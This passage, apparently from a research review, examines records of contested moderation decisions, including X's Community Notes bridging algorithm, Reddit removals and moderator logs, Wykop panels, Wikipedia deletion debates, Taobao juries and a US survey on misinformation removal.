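Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the rater's intercept, $i_u$, measures how generously that person rates. The note's intercept, $i_n$, measures how much people like the note whatever their viewpoint. The two factors, $f_u$ and $f_n$, place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating if they fall on the same side of zero and lowers it if they fall on opposite sides.

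The program adjusts all the numbers to make its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting to a handful of ratings. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, so the program attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can.

For example, let the overall mean be 0.2 and let two equally generous raters, with intercepts of zero, sit at +0.8 and −0.8. They read a note that exposes a fake giveaway and another that disputes a claim about an election:

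| Note | Intercept | Factor | Predicted rating at +0.8 | Predicted rating at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake giveaway | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Election claim | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.26 |

The first prediction is 0.2 + 0 + 0.45 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.69. The −0.26 is outside the rating scale because the formula can produce values below zero, and it amounts to a firm "not helpful".

X normally requires a note's intercept to exceed 0.40, so the giveaway note qualifies and the election note doesn't. A simple average could have reversed the result. If 90% of the raters were at +0.8, the election note would average 0.75 and the giveaway note 0.68.

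The election note would also fail another check, which requires a note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this check, along with a filter that drops raters whose verdicts match the modelled outcome less than two-thirds of the time. X also requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, looks for cliques of people who rate together, and runs separate models for some topics, regions and languages. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has since late 2025 used a further model to publish some notes with fewer ratings, after the main model has evaluated them.

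The filter on raters makes sense for a company that wants reliable notes, but it harms a study of disagreement because it treats people who consistently and sincerely dissent the same as careless raters. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the model to the raw ratings.

Unlike a tally of wins, the raw ratings also help to distinguish a 60–40 split caused by careless rating from one caused by disagreement. If the 40 negative ratings are careless, they should be scattered along the line, and the note's factor will stay near zero. If they come mostly from one end, the factor will be large. The status X gives a note is much less informative. In January 2025, 88.1% of all notes were in the category "needs more ratings", which included both notes that hardly anyone had rated and notes that had divided hundreds of people.

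The Community Notes model can also be applied to other questions. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) fitted it to "agree" and "disagree" votes on statements about the conflict. They combined it with a simpler bridging method, which ranks each statement by its support in whichever group likes it least. That method requires the organisers to define the groups in advance, whereas the Community Notes model infers the groups from the votes. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, and at least 84% on each side supported the final statements. A platform could similarly ask its volunteers whether a post is acceptable under a given rule, and use their answers to map disagreement about how the rule applies.

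### A second axis of disagreement

The model can detect a divided crowd only if the division runs along its single axis. X uses one axis "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking noise for a pattern) and expects to add more as the data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by refitting the base model with two axes and giving each note and each rater a position on both. They used 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

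An extra axis always lets a model fit existing data more closely, so the real test is whether it predicts ratings that the model hasn't seen. Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured the error on the hidden ones:

| Axes | Prediction error | Reduction from adding the axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | – |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
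| Three | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second axis cuts the error by a further 6%, and the third barely reduces it. These figures come from a smaller release of 55.7 million ratings, because X keeps only its latest data online and the release had shrunk by July 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos had earlier compared one axis with two on the larger release, where the second axis also reduced the error, from 0.2936 to 0.2784.

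They also randomly shuffled the rating values among the same pairs of raters and notes. The second axis then did not improve prediction, yet it accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions. A large share of variation therefore does not, on its own, show that a second axis is real.

In a harder test, Andreou and Sirivianos checked whether the second axis describes a person's outlook or merely a note's subject. They set aside every note about COVID or Ukraine and learned the raters' positions from eight other topics. Keeping those positions fixed, they used a random half of the ratings on each excluded topic to place its notes, then predicted the other half. Adding the second axis reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. The improvement vanished when they shuffled the raters' positions on that axis. So how people rate notes on guns,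 elections or scams helps predict which of them will like a particular note about vaccines.

The program doesn't label its axes. Andreou and Sirivianos interpreted them by using keywords to sort notes into topics. The table below shows some of their results. The fourth column shows how far notes typically lie from the centre of the main axis, in either direction.

| Topic | Notes | Published | Distance from centre, main axis | Average position, second axis |
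|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.267 | −0.046 |
| Ukraine/Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.307 | −0.195 |
| COVID/vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.438 | −0.194 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.495 | −0.047 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.530 | −0.025 |
| Israel/Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.403 | −0.091 |

They interpret the main axis as left versus right because immigration and elections divide people most strongly along it, while scams hardly divide them. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes on COVID and Ukraine have the averages furthest from its centre. Notes on Israel and Gaza spread about as widely on the second axis as on the main one, but their average on the second is small because they fall on both sides of its centre. Immigration notes, by contrast, divide people along the main axis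 alone.

Outside data support the political reading. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared X's single factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. Andreou and Sirivianos cite its finding that the factor follows a left–right scale and also partly tracks hostility to elites, as one would expect if X were combining two kinds of disagreement into one factor.

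The label "institutional trust" is much less certain than the existence of a second axis. In Andreou and Sirivianos's COVID and Ukraine test, the second axis correlated about equally strongly with both axes from their main analysis (−0.26 and 0.26). They did not directly measure trust in institutions. Part of the axis may reflect region, language or how generous people are with their ratings.

### Notes that unite left and right but still divide people

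Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at how often X publishes notes that divide people only on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, they selected the fifth that divided raters least along political lines and sorted these notes into five groups by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the centre and 11.7% of those in the furthest group.

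The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes far out on the second axis attract fewer ratings, and X seldom publishes notes with few ratings. Without a minimum, the share falls from 45.8% to 2.7%, which exaggerates the effect of the disagreement itself. X published only 0.45% of notes with the opposite profile, which divide left from right but not along the second axis.

A one-axis model can easily misrepresent such a note. Suppose a note about vaccine side effects cites a health agency, and the overall mean is 0.2, the note's intercept 0.2, its political factor zero and its trust factor 0.7. Raters at +0.8 on the trust axis should rate it 0.96, and raters at −0.8 should rate it −0.16. If each political camp contains equal numbers of both, the average rating is 0.40 in both camps. A model with only the political axis would therefore predict a middling rating from everyone, even though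 half the raters strongly approve of the note and the rest reject it.

Adding a second axis would not get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in the two-axis model too and the present rule would still reject them. Some may be worse notes. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show these notes and whether the tiny improvement from a third axis is real.

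These notes are good candidates for a researcher looking for contested content, who doesn't need to decide what X should display. The one-axis model groups them with notes that nobody cares about. The two axes also need different treatment, because among people with at least 50 ratings, political positions form two clusters while positions on the second axis form a continuous spread. Comparing "the two sides" is reasonable for immigration, but for vaccines any line between trusting and distrusting raters would be fairly arbitrary.

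### Who rates, who writes and in which language

A small group supplies most of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos report a Gini coefficient of 0.718, where 0 means that everyone rates equally often and 1 means that one person does all the rating. The busiest 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings, an average of about 4,600 each. The busiest 10% cast 61.5%, and the other 90% cast an average of about 85 each.

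*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that these enthusiasts are more selective about what they rate and substantially more polarised than contributors as a whole. The study also reran X's algorithm with different pools of raters to see which notes would appear, and describes the system as structurally unstable. A map of disagreement drawn from these ratings mostly shows how very active contributors disagree.

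The map also misplaces people who have rated few notes, because the penalty on large values pulls them towards the neutral middle (Goyal, Arora and Goel, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, 2026). Andreou and Sirivianos find a single peak at the centre when they plot all raters, but two political camps when they keep only those with at least 50 ratings. Much of the apparent moderate majority is therefore an effect of missing data.

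Volunteers also choose what to rate. *Needs More Ratings* cites evidence that they disproportionately rate content they disagree with. Suppose 1,000 left-leaning volunteers see a note. 950 of them think it is fine and don't rate it, and the 50 who dislike it do. The record then shows the left unanimously against the note. Unappealed removals present the same problem. The tests on hidden ratings can't detect it because those ratings also come from people who chose to give them. Detecting it would require a random sample of volunteers to rate notes they had not picked.

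The notes lean too. Andreou and Sirivianos find a correlation of 0.538 between authors' political positions and those of their notes, and 0.358 on the second axis. Authors place 71.2% of notes on their own political side, when chance would give 50%. Only 9.4% of strongly partisan raters write notes that consistently stay near the centre. Some of the correlation may arise because people write and rate on the same topics. (AI accounts have also written notes since late 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, though people still rate them.)

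Some languages are barely represented in Community Notes. Stewart and colleagues classified 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 and found 79 languages, but 62% of the notes were in English. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note that reached "helpful" status. Among the larger languages, the share of notes that reached it ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian.

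A low publication rate in one language may reflect a shortage of raters rather than more disagreement among its speakers. X had published 7.8% of the notes in Greek script that Andreou and Sirivianos studied, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But the median Greek note had only 19 ratings, about half the global median. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate. The Greek shortfall came mostly from a lack of raters, but lowering the publication threshold for small languages would make it easier for a small organised group to get its notes published.

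The data from Stewart and colleagues include plenty of notes in Portuguese (42,140), but a count by language doesn't show how many came from Portugal and how many from Brazil. Inês might find that the map describes how Brazilians disagree.

### When a campaign looks like a disagreement

Organised groups can create the appearance of a dispute. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note, which corrected a story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, had already reached "helpful" status. It lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the channel was responsible, but the article reports at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another.

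Truong and colleagues used simulations to estimate how large a coordinated group of raters would have to be to suppress helpful notes. They ran X's published code on artificial ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They had set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. When about 20% of raters coordinated against helpful notes with a particular slant, the algorithm stopped publishing any of those notes, while other notes were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or preferred notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

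Manipulation can also push lower-quality notes over the threshold. In a study with members of X's team, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could do this for up to 10.7% of such notes. Their estimate covers only the core model, not the extra checks X runs alongside it. X has since added countermeasures.

Even without bad actors, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in most of the simulations by Truong and colleagues. That figure depends on how they assumed people rate, and real notes have no agreed "true helpfulness" to check it against. Still, a researcher shouldn't treat an unpublished note as one that people rejected.

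For preference research, suppression of notes may do less damage than false disagreement. If subscribers to a channel rate a correct note unhelpful because somebody told them to, the model can record a partisan split over a fact that few of them had considered. A sharp fall in published notes from one side would be a warning sign. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. But a change in the news, for example, could also cause X to publish fewer notes from one side.

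### What happened when X dropped majority rule

Even sincere ratings may depend on how X counts them. The switch to bridging in 2022 makes it possible to check this, because many of the same people rated notes under both rules and a banner on the rating screen told them about the change. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 English-language notes, with about 2,200 raters in each period.

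In the bridging model fitted to both periods, raters and notes formed two distinct camps before the switch. Afterwards the camps were less distinct, and the change built up over several months. The pattern held among people who rated in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain it. Those people also became slightly less generous with "helpful" ratings.

Bertani and colleagues then checked the result without relying on the model's positions. They built a network in which each link shows whether one contributor mostly approved or disapproved of another's notes. They split the network into two camps with as few misfits as possible, counting as a misfit any link that showed approval between camps or disapproval within one. Their *alignment* score compares the number of misfits with the number in the same network after approval and disapproval are randomly shuffled. The score was 0.740 before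 the switch, meaning the real network had 74% fewer misfits than the shuffled ones, and 0.649 afterwards.

The share of negative links, which Bertani and colleagues call *antagonism*, rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors disapproved of one another more often but less predictably along party lines. Disagreement would therefore seem to have increased if a developer measured it by counting negative ratings, but to have fallen if the developer measured how well a person's side predicts their verdict.

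The study's title is stronger than a before-and-after comparison can support. The number of people submitting ratings, counted before X's filters removed most of them, more than doubled from 6,155 to 12,813. The news also changed, with the invasion of Ukraine beginning four days before the switch. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation. The margins of error on their alignment scores, about 0.001, are also misleadingly narrow because they account only for the random shuffling, not for which contributors happened to be observed.

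It is also unclear whether the notes improved. The researchers recruited outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from each period, with ten people per note. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The model's estimates of note helpfulness did not change significantly either.

Negative ratings may have risen partly because X rewards volunteers for anticipating a note's final status. New contributors can't write notes until their ratings have helped five notes reach a final status. Bertani and colleagues suggest that "not helpful" is the easier way to earn this credit, because a rater needs to spot only one obvious flaw, whereas a careful "helpful" rating requires checking the sources. A newcomer's "not helpful" may therefore be partly a guess about what other raters will decide. Researchers could look for this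 by comparing people's ratings before they write their first note with their ratings afterward, when they no longer need the credit to start writing.

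## Disputes in volunteer-moderated communities

Users on Reddit, the Polish site Wykop, Wikipedia and some Chinese platforms judge posts, articles or complaints directly, whereas Community Notes volunteers rate only the notes. Some of the resulting records include the disputed text, the rule and even the arguments.

### What a hundred Reddit communities removed

Reddit consists of communities called *subreddits*, each with its own topic. Paid staff run the site as a whole, but volunteer moderators have great latitude to write and enforce the rules of each subreddit, as *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) explains. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits.

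Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, used removals from 2016 and 2017 to compare the norms that moderators enforced. They saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down. After cleaning the data, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits.

Moderators rule only on comments in their own subreddit, so the researchers could not compare their decisions directly. Instead they trained a classifier for each subreddit on its removed and surviving comments. Each of the 100 classifiers then predicted, for every removed comment, whether its own subreddit would have removed it too. The researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments by topic and read samples to work out which norm each topic violated. They found 8 norms that nearly every subreddit enforced,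 21 that groups of subreddits shared and 15 specific to a single subreddit.

At least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed violations such as racist slurs and personal attacks. However, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a violation only in a group of three subreddits for videos, animated images and old photographs. In r/AskReddit, moderators apparently removed comments that only said thanks.

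These comparisons are between classifiers' predictions, which were often wrong. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on F1, a measure that combines how many removals a classifier catches with how often its removal predictions are right. If two subreddits had identical norms and their classifiers were each right 71% of the time, with independent errors, the classifiers would disagree on about 41% of comments. Real classifiers probably make some of the same errors, which would reduce that figure, but some of the apparent differences between communities must come from classifier error.

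The surviving comments can't all be treated as acceptable speech either. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimate that moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020–21. The record doesn't show whether moderators approved the remaining violations or never saw them.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also did not know why moderators had removed a given comment. *MoMoE* (2025), which reuses the same removals to build moderation software, used the language model GPT-4o to choose the rule that each comment had broken. Those labels reflect GPT-4o's reading of the rules and may not match the moderators' reasons.

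*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) finds that subreddits with the same general norm, such as "Be civil", differ in what they treat as a violation, so matching communities by their written rules would not ensure that they apply the same standards. The wording of rules also changes over time. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) assembled 10,183 archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, covering 2011 to 2023, which could help a researcher compare an old removal with the rule in force at the time.

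### When moderators overrule one another

A removed comment shows only how a case ended, but some subreddits publish moderation logs that list each approval and removal and who made it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million such actions from 24 subreddits over five years. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on it. These cases are close to contested items because different moderators judged the same comment in the same community, although the later moderator may have seen more of the conversation.

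Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven is disputed, but their underlying figure is 13.5% of all actions. A dispute takes at least two actions, so if they did count actions, less than 8% of the comments were disputed.

In many of these disputes, a person disagreed with a keyword filter's decision. One filter meant to catch discussion of transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. A human usually restored the comment, in most cases to correct a simple error.

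The share of disputes that are between humans is unclear. In one count, Alipour and colleagues find that 54% of disputes involve only human moderators. In another, 87% start with a bot and end with a human, and only 8% start and end with a human. They don't reconcile the two counts, and a researcher looking for examples of human disagreement would need to know which is right.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. It could also mean that senior moderators make the final decision whether or not their judgment is better. The study treats the last action in each case as the correct answer, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

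That choice also affects what a model can learn from the data. Given the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules, the language model Llama 70B scored 0.61 on cases that humans had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, where random guessing would score about 0.5. A model can't predict an outcome from the text if it depends on who happened to act last. But the model did equally badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, so a low score doesn't prove that people disagreed.

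Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the rate of disputes may differ elsewhere.

### How a longer appeal form changes the record

Public moderation logs leave out the user's side of a dispute. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) lists the actions in one collection of these logs, which include 902 bans and 141 unbans but no appeals. Banned users appeal by replying privately to the ban notice, which sends a message to the moderators.

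In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) studied appeals in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Moderators there had complained that a user could appeal with one sentence, while moderators had to look through the user's history and ask questions. The researchers built a bot that answered each appeal with a link to a form and hid the appeal from moderators until the user completed the form.

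The form asked users to copy out the reason for the ban, explain the rule in their own words, describe what had led to their behaviour and say what they might do differently. They also had to choose which of five sample comments the community should allow. The median completion time was just under five minutes.

From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each user who appealed to the ordinary process or to the form. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts:

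| | Ordinary process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form almost tripled the success rate among the appeals that moderators saw because 70% of users abandoned their appeals, while the number of successful appeals hardly changed. An analyst who saw only the moderators' inbox might wrongly conclude that r/pics had started banning people carelessly, or that its moderators had become lenient. Random assignment makes this much firmer evidence than a comparison between platforms with different forms, because the two groups should have been alike at the start.

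Some users were more likely to give up than others. In the form group, software rated 57 users' first messages as toxic, and only 5 of those users completed the form, compared with about a third of the others. Atreja and colleagues also trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict an appeal's success from its first message. A rise of 10 percentage points in the predicted chance of success was associated with 40% higher odds of completing the form.

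Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form discouraged insincere users while leaving the number of successful appeals about the same. The sample is too small to be sure that the number held steady. By a standard calculation, the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 40% in successful appeals to a rise of more than a quarter. The form also gave moderators information they would otherwise have lacked, so some users may have won because they explained themselves better. Others with a good case may have given up, and the two effects could offset each other in the total. The researchers warn that people whose first language isn't English may have found the questions harder.

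The form's questions matter as much as its length for research on preferences. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to unban people who apologised and less likely to unban those who did not accept their mistake. A user who understands the rule but thinks it is wrong has no good answer when asked what she would do differently, so she can give up, pretend to agree or lose the appeal. One moderator worried that an automated system would reject someone who sincerely asked what was wrong with a banned word. Such a form makes a platform's set of appeals tidier but probably excludes some of the objections that are most useful for studying contested rules.

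### Five votes and one label on Wykop

Wykop, often called the Polish Reddit, collects several opinions on a reported post before anyone appeals. According to *BAN-PL* (Kołos, Okulska et al., 2023), five moderators assess the post independently and the majority decides. Wykop had 14 of these moderators, recruited from its users and trained by the site. If the post's author appeals, the case goes to moderators who took no part in the first vote, and any further appeal goes to the site's administrators.

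Wykop receives 30,000 to 60,000 reports a month. Moderators re-evaluate 1% to 2% of them and find 3% to 5% of those appeals valid, or between 9 and 60 a month. TikTok's reversal rate, by comparison, was 46%. Five votes may well prevent many of the mistakes that a single moderator or a classifier would make. But the success rate would also be low if the second panel simply shared the first panel's views.

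The individual votes could help to explain the low rate. If 60% of moderators would remove a post and each vote is an independent draw, a panel of five removes it 68% of the time, and a second panel would restore it in 32% of appeals. If 95% of moderators would remove the post, a second panel would almost never restore it. A success rate of 4% could arise if one appealed post in eight divided moderators 60–40 and nearly all moderators would remove the rest. The same rate could arise if moderators agreed about everything and the first panel had misread 4% of the posts. In the first case, about half of the removals of divided posts would have come from 3–2 votes, while in the second, hardly any removals need have been that close.

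According to Wykop, 3–2 votes are rare and most decisions are 5–0 or 4–1. If each moderator had a pseudonym, as Community Notes raters do, an analyst could use even the 4–1 votes to tell a generally strict moderator from one who dissents only on, say, jokes about religion.

BAN-PL, a dataset built by Kołos and colleagues, uses only two labels, "harmful" and "neutral". It contains 691,662 posts and comments, half with each label, and the researchers have released 24,000 of them. The harmful half is mixed. Moderators had removed 57% of it under the broad heading "inappropriate", and a classifier then picked out the posts that resembled hate or personal attacks.

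The neutral half of BAN-PL comes from main-page posts that had stayed up for at least 48 hours without a ban or a report. This rule excludes reported posts that moderators decided to keep, and moderators find that 49% of reported content follows the rules. BAN-PL therefore has no record of cases where a user wanted a post removed and the panel disagreed, as when someone like Daniel reports a cartoon and loses.

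### Arguments about deletion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers explain their disagreements in public. *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?* (Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein, 2023) describes the process for deleting articles. Any editor can propose a deletion, and others then argue for keeping the article, deleting it or merging it with another. They often cite a policy, such as notability, which requires a topic to be important enough for an encyclopedia. An administrator reads the discussion and decides.

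English Wikipedia also has a *deletion review*, where editors can argue that the person who closed a discussion misjudged the consensus, or present significant new information. It isn't meant to be a second vote on the article.

In an invented case, a cartoon causes a row in Lisbon, and somebody writes an article about the cartoon. An editor proposes deletion because only two local newspapers covered the row. Five people support deletion, and four reply that two newspapers are enough. The administrator decides that the five have the stronger argument and deletes the article. One of the four asks for a review. The reviewers agree that the discussion reached no consensus, and they restore the article because articles normally stay unless there is a consensus to delete them. Their decision is only about whether there was consensus, not about whether the cartoon is notable. A dataset that recorded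 the case as "deleted, then restored" would make it look like a correction, although the nine editors still disagree.

Kaffee and colleagues turned Wikipedia's deletion discussions into a dataset covering 2005 to 2022. Each entry has the article's title, an editor's comment, the editor's position and the policy cited. The English part has 437,770 comments, of which 64% favour deletion and 25% favour keeping the article.

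The dataset includes only comments that cite a policy, which make up just 20% of English comments and as few as 2% of those in German and Turkish. Editors who cite policies probably know Wikipedia's rules better than those who only say that an article is useful, so the dataset over-represents people who argue from those rules. It also omits usernames to protect privacy, so nobody can use it to follow an editor from one discussion to the next.

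Readers can't always tell from an editor's argument which policy the editor cited. The researchers hid the positions and policies in 100 comments and asked someone familiar with Wikipedia to fill them in. The annotator matched the editor's position 88% of the time and the policy 55% of the time. The 55% is a good score, since there were 94 policies to choose from and some of them overlap. The overlap also means that two editors who cite different policies may be making much the same argument.

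Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, collected whole discussions with their outcomes, including 18,528 from English Wikipedia. One outcome is "no consensus", which is rare in moderation records because most systems require a yes or no in every case. This makes it a natural place to look for contested items. The models they trained were very poor at predicting it, and their guesses were split almost evenly among "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". The label needs checking case by case, since a discussion can also end without consensus when too few people take part.

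Researchers can extend these records with the software package presented in *WiDe-analysis* (2024), which builds a dataset of deletion discussions for any chosen period. But the editors in these discussions mostly argue about what belongs in an encyclopedia, so someone who votes to delete an article about Inês's cartoon may still find the cartoon funny.

### Juries of buyers and sellers

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, lets volunteers vote on disputes between users. According to Alizila's *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, the juries first heard cases from merchants who thought Taobao had penalised them unfairly, and in 2013 Taobao added consumers' complaints against merchants. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, studied 618,329 of these consumer disputes from June 2016 to February 2018. In a typical case, a buyer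 wants a refund because the goods don't match the description.

About 155,500 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. They saw anonymized evidence from both sides and voted independently. Each case was decided by majority, with the win going to the first side to reach 7 or 16 votes, depending on the period. Taobao assigned cases roughly at random, and Kwan and colleagues knew whether each juror was registered as a buyer or a seller.

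Comparing how buyers and sellers voted on the same case made it possible to measure *in-group bias*, the tendency to side with one's own group, without knowing which side deserved to win. Seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller. Since sellers receive about 40% of all votes, this is a relative increase of roughly 10%. The gap was larger in close cases. In a simulation, the bias changed the result of at most 2% of cases.

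Taobao's merchants had complained that juries full of buyers were unfair to them. They were right, but the bias was small, and jurors disagreed far more than it can explain. In the median case, a third of the votes went to the seller. A developer who recorded only whether each juror was a buyer or a seller would therefore miss most of the reasons jurors disagreed.

Experience made a much bigger difference. The gap was as large as 23 points among jurors with no experience, and it shrank by 95% by the time jurors reached the sample's median level of experience. Kwan and colleagues think that jurors learn to act as judges and come to understand the other side. Jurors also see how their past cases ended, so they may be learning how Taobao juries usually vote, although they earn the same points whether or not they side with the majority. Either way, the most active 10% of jurors cast more than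 90% of the votes, so most votes in the record come from people who no longer vote like ordinary buyers and sellers.

Fewer than 100 of the more than 600,000 Taobao cases were marked as appealed. An analyst who had only the appeals would have concluded that almost none of the disputes were controversial, but the votes show that juries often split.

Weibo, a Chinese social network, used similar juries to decide whether reported posts broke its rules, a question closer to the one about Inês's cartoon. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions* uses the random assignment of stricter and more lenient jurors to estimate how a jury's votes affected the people it judged. On average, users who faced more votes against them posted far fewer offensive terms for a short time. Women, whose juries were largely male, showed no such effect. The verdicts of a jury that leaves out half of the users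 may reflect a norm that the other half doesn't accept.

### How far a local norm travels

Each record keeps something that the others lose:

| Record | What survives | Who decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit removals | Comment and subreddit | Volunteer moderators and their bots | Reasons, votes and appeals |
| Reddit public logs | Each approval and removal | Moderators of subreddits that opted in | The user's argument and most reasons |
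| BAN-PL | Post and majority label | Five of Wykop's 14 moderators | Vote counts and reported posts that stayed up |
| Wikipedia datasets | Arguments, positions, some policies and outcomes | Editors who join in, then an administrator | The article and the editors' identities |
| Taobao jury data | Each vote and the juror's role and experience | Volunteer buyers and sellers | The evidence in the case |

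A study of contested items needs both the votes and the material being judged. BAN-PL omits the votes, and the Taobao data include them but leave out the evidence. Wykop could provide both by publishing the five votes it already collects on each post.

A more complete record would still describe only one community's norms. People who dislike a subreddit's rules can go elsewhere, so those who stay may agree with one another more than the public does. The Reddit comparison suggests that the norms most communities share are mainly uncontroversial, such as the norm against racist slurs. Norms on divisive questions, such as how to treat hostility towards immigrants, vary between subreddits.

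Even agreement across nearly all of the 100 subreddits can be misleading. One of the eight shared norms prohibits abusing or criticising moderators, which moderators everywhere have an interest in prohibiting, but their users might well vote against that norm. Another prohibits opposing political views about Donald Trump, but which views count as opposing depends on the subreddit. A model trained on the pooled removals could learn to avoid discussing Trump, which may not be what either side wants.

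In a small test of how well one group's norm matches another's, Kołos and colleagues asked three Wykop moderators to judge 134 Twitter posts that annotators for a Polish research dataset had labelled as harmful. The moderators found only 40% of them offensive. They also disagreed among themselves, although all three had the same training and followed the same policy. Their agreement was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from missing context, because the moderators did not see the surrounding conversation as they normally would. Still, a developer who used the moderators' labels as "what Polish users find offensive" would get a very different model from one who used the annotators' labels.

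## Surveys and experiments that check the records against independent judgments

In all the records discussed so far, someone other than the researcher chose what people would judge. A user decided to appeal, a reader reported a post, or a volunteer picked a note to rate. In a survey, researchers choose the cases and can ask people about them who would never have filed a complaint. Surveys have gaps too, because researchers often have to use invented posts or real comments removed from their context.

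### Deciding about invented posts

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans what they would do about posts containing false or misleading claims on four subjects. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender, education, ethnicity and region. Each person judged 16 cases in late 2021, for a total of 40,845 judgments:

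| Subject of the posts | Would remove the posts | Would suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Opposition to vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a case at once. They varied who had posted, that person's party and number of followers, whether it was a repeat offence, and what harm followed. Comparing the average answer with and without a feature shows how much that feature matters. Severe harm made people 9 percentage points more likely to remove the posts and 19 points more likely to suspend the account. A repeat offence added 4 and 17 points, respectively. Researchers can't separate these effects using an appeal log, because repeat offenders may also write worse posts.

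Who held the account made little difference overall, and people were not harsher on accounts from the opposing party. But Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to remove posts. Republicans were almost evenly split on three subjects and mostly preferred not to remove posts denying climate change.

Some of that gap could be a disagreement about facts. Among Democrats, 84% rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, compared with 32% of Republicans, and people who believe a post is true have an obvious reason to keep it. Kozyreva and colleagues repeated the comparison among people with accurate beliefs about the subject, and Republicans were still less willing to act. This is good evidence of a difference in values, although the study did not randomly assign beliefs, and people who agree on one fact may disagree on others.

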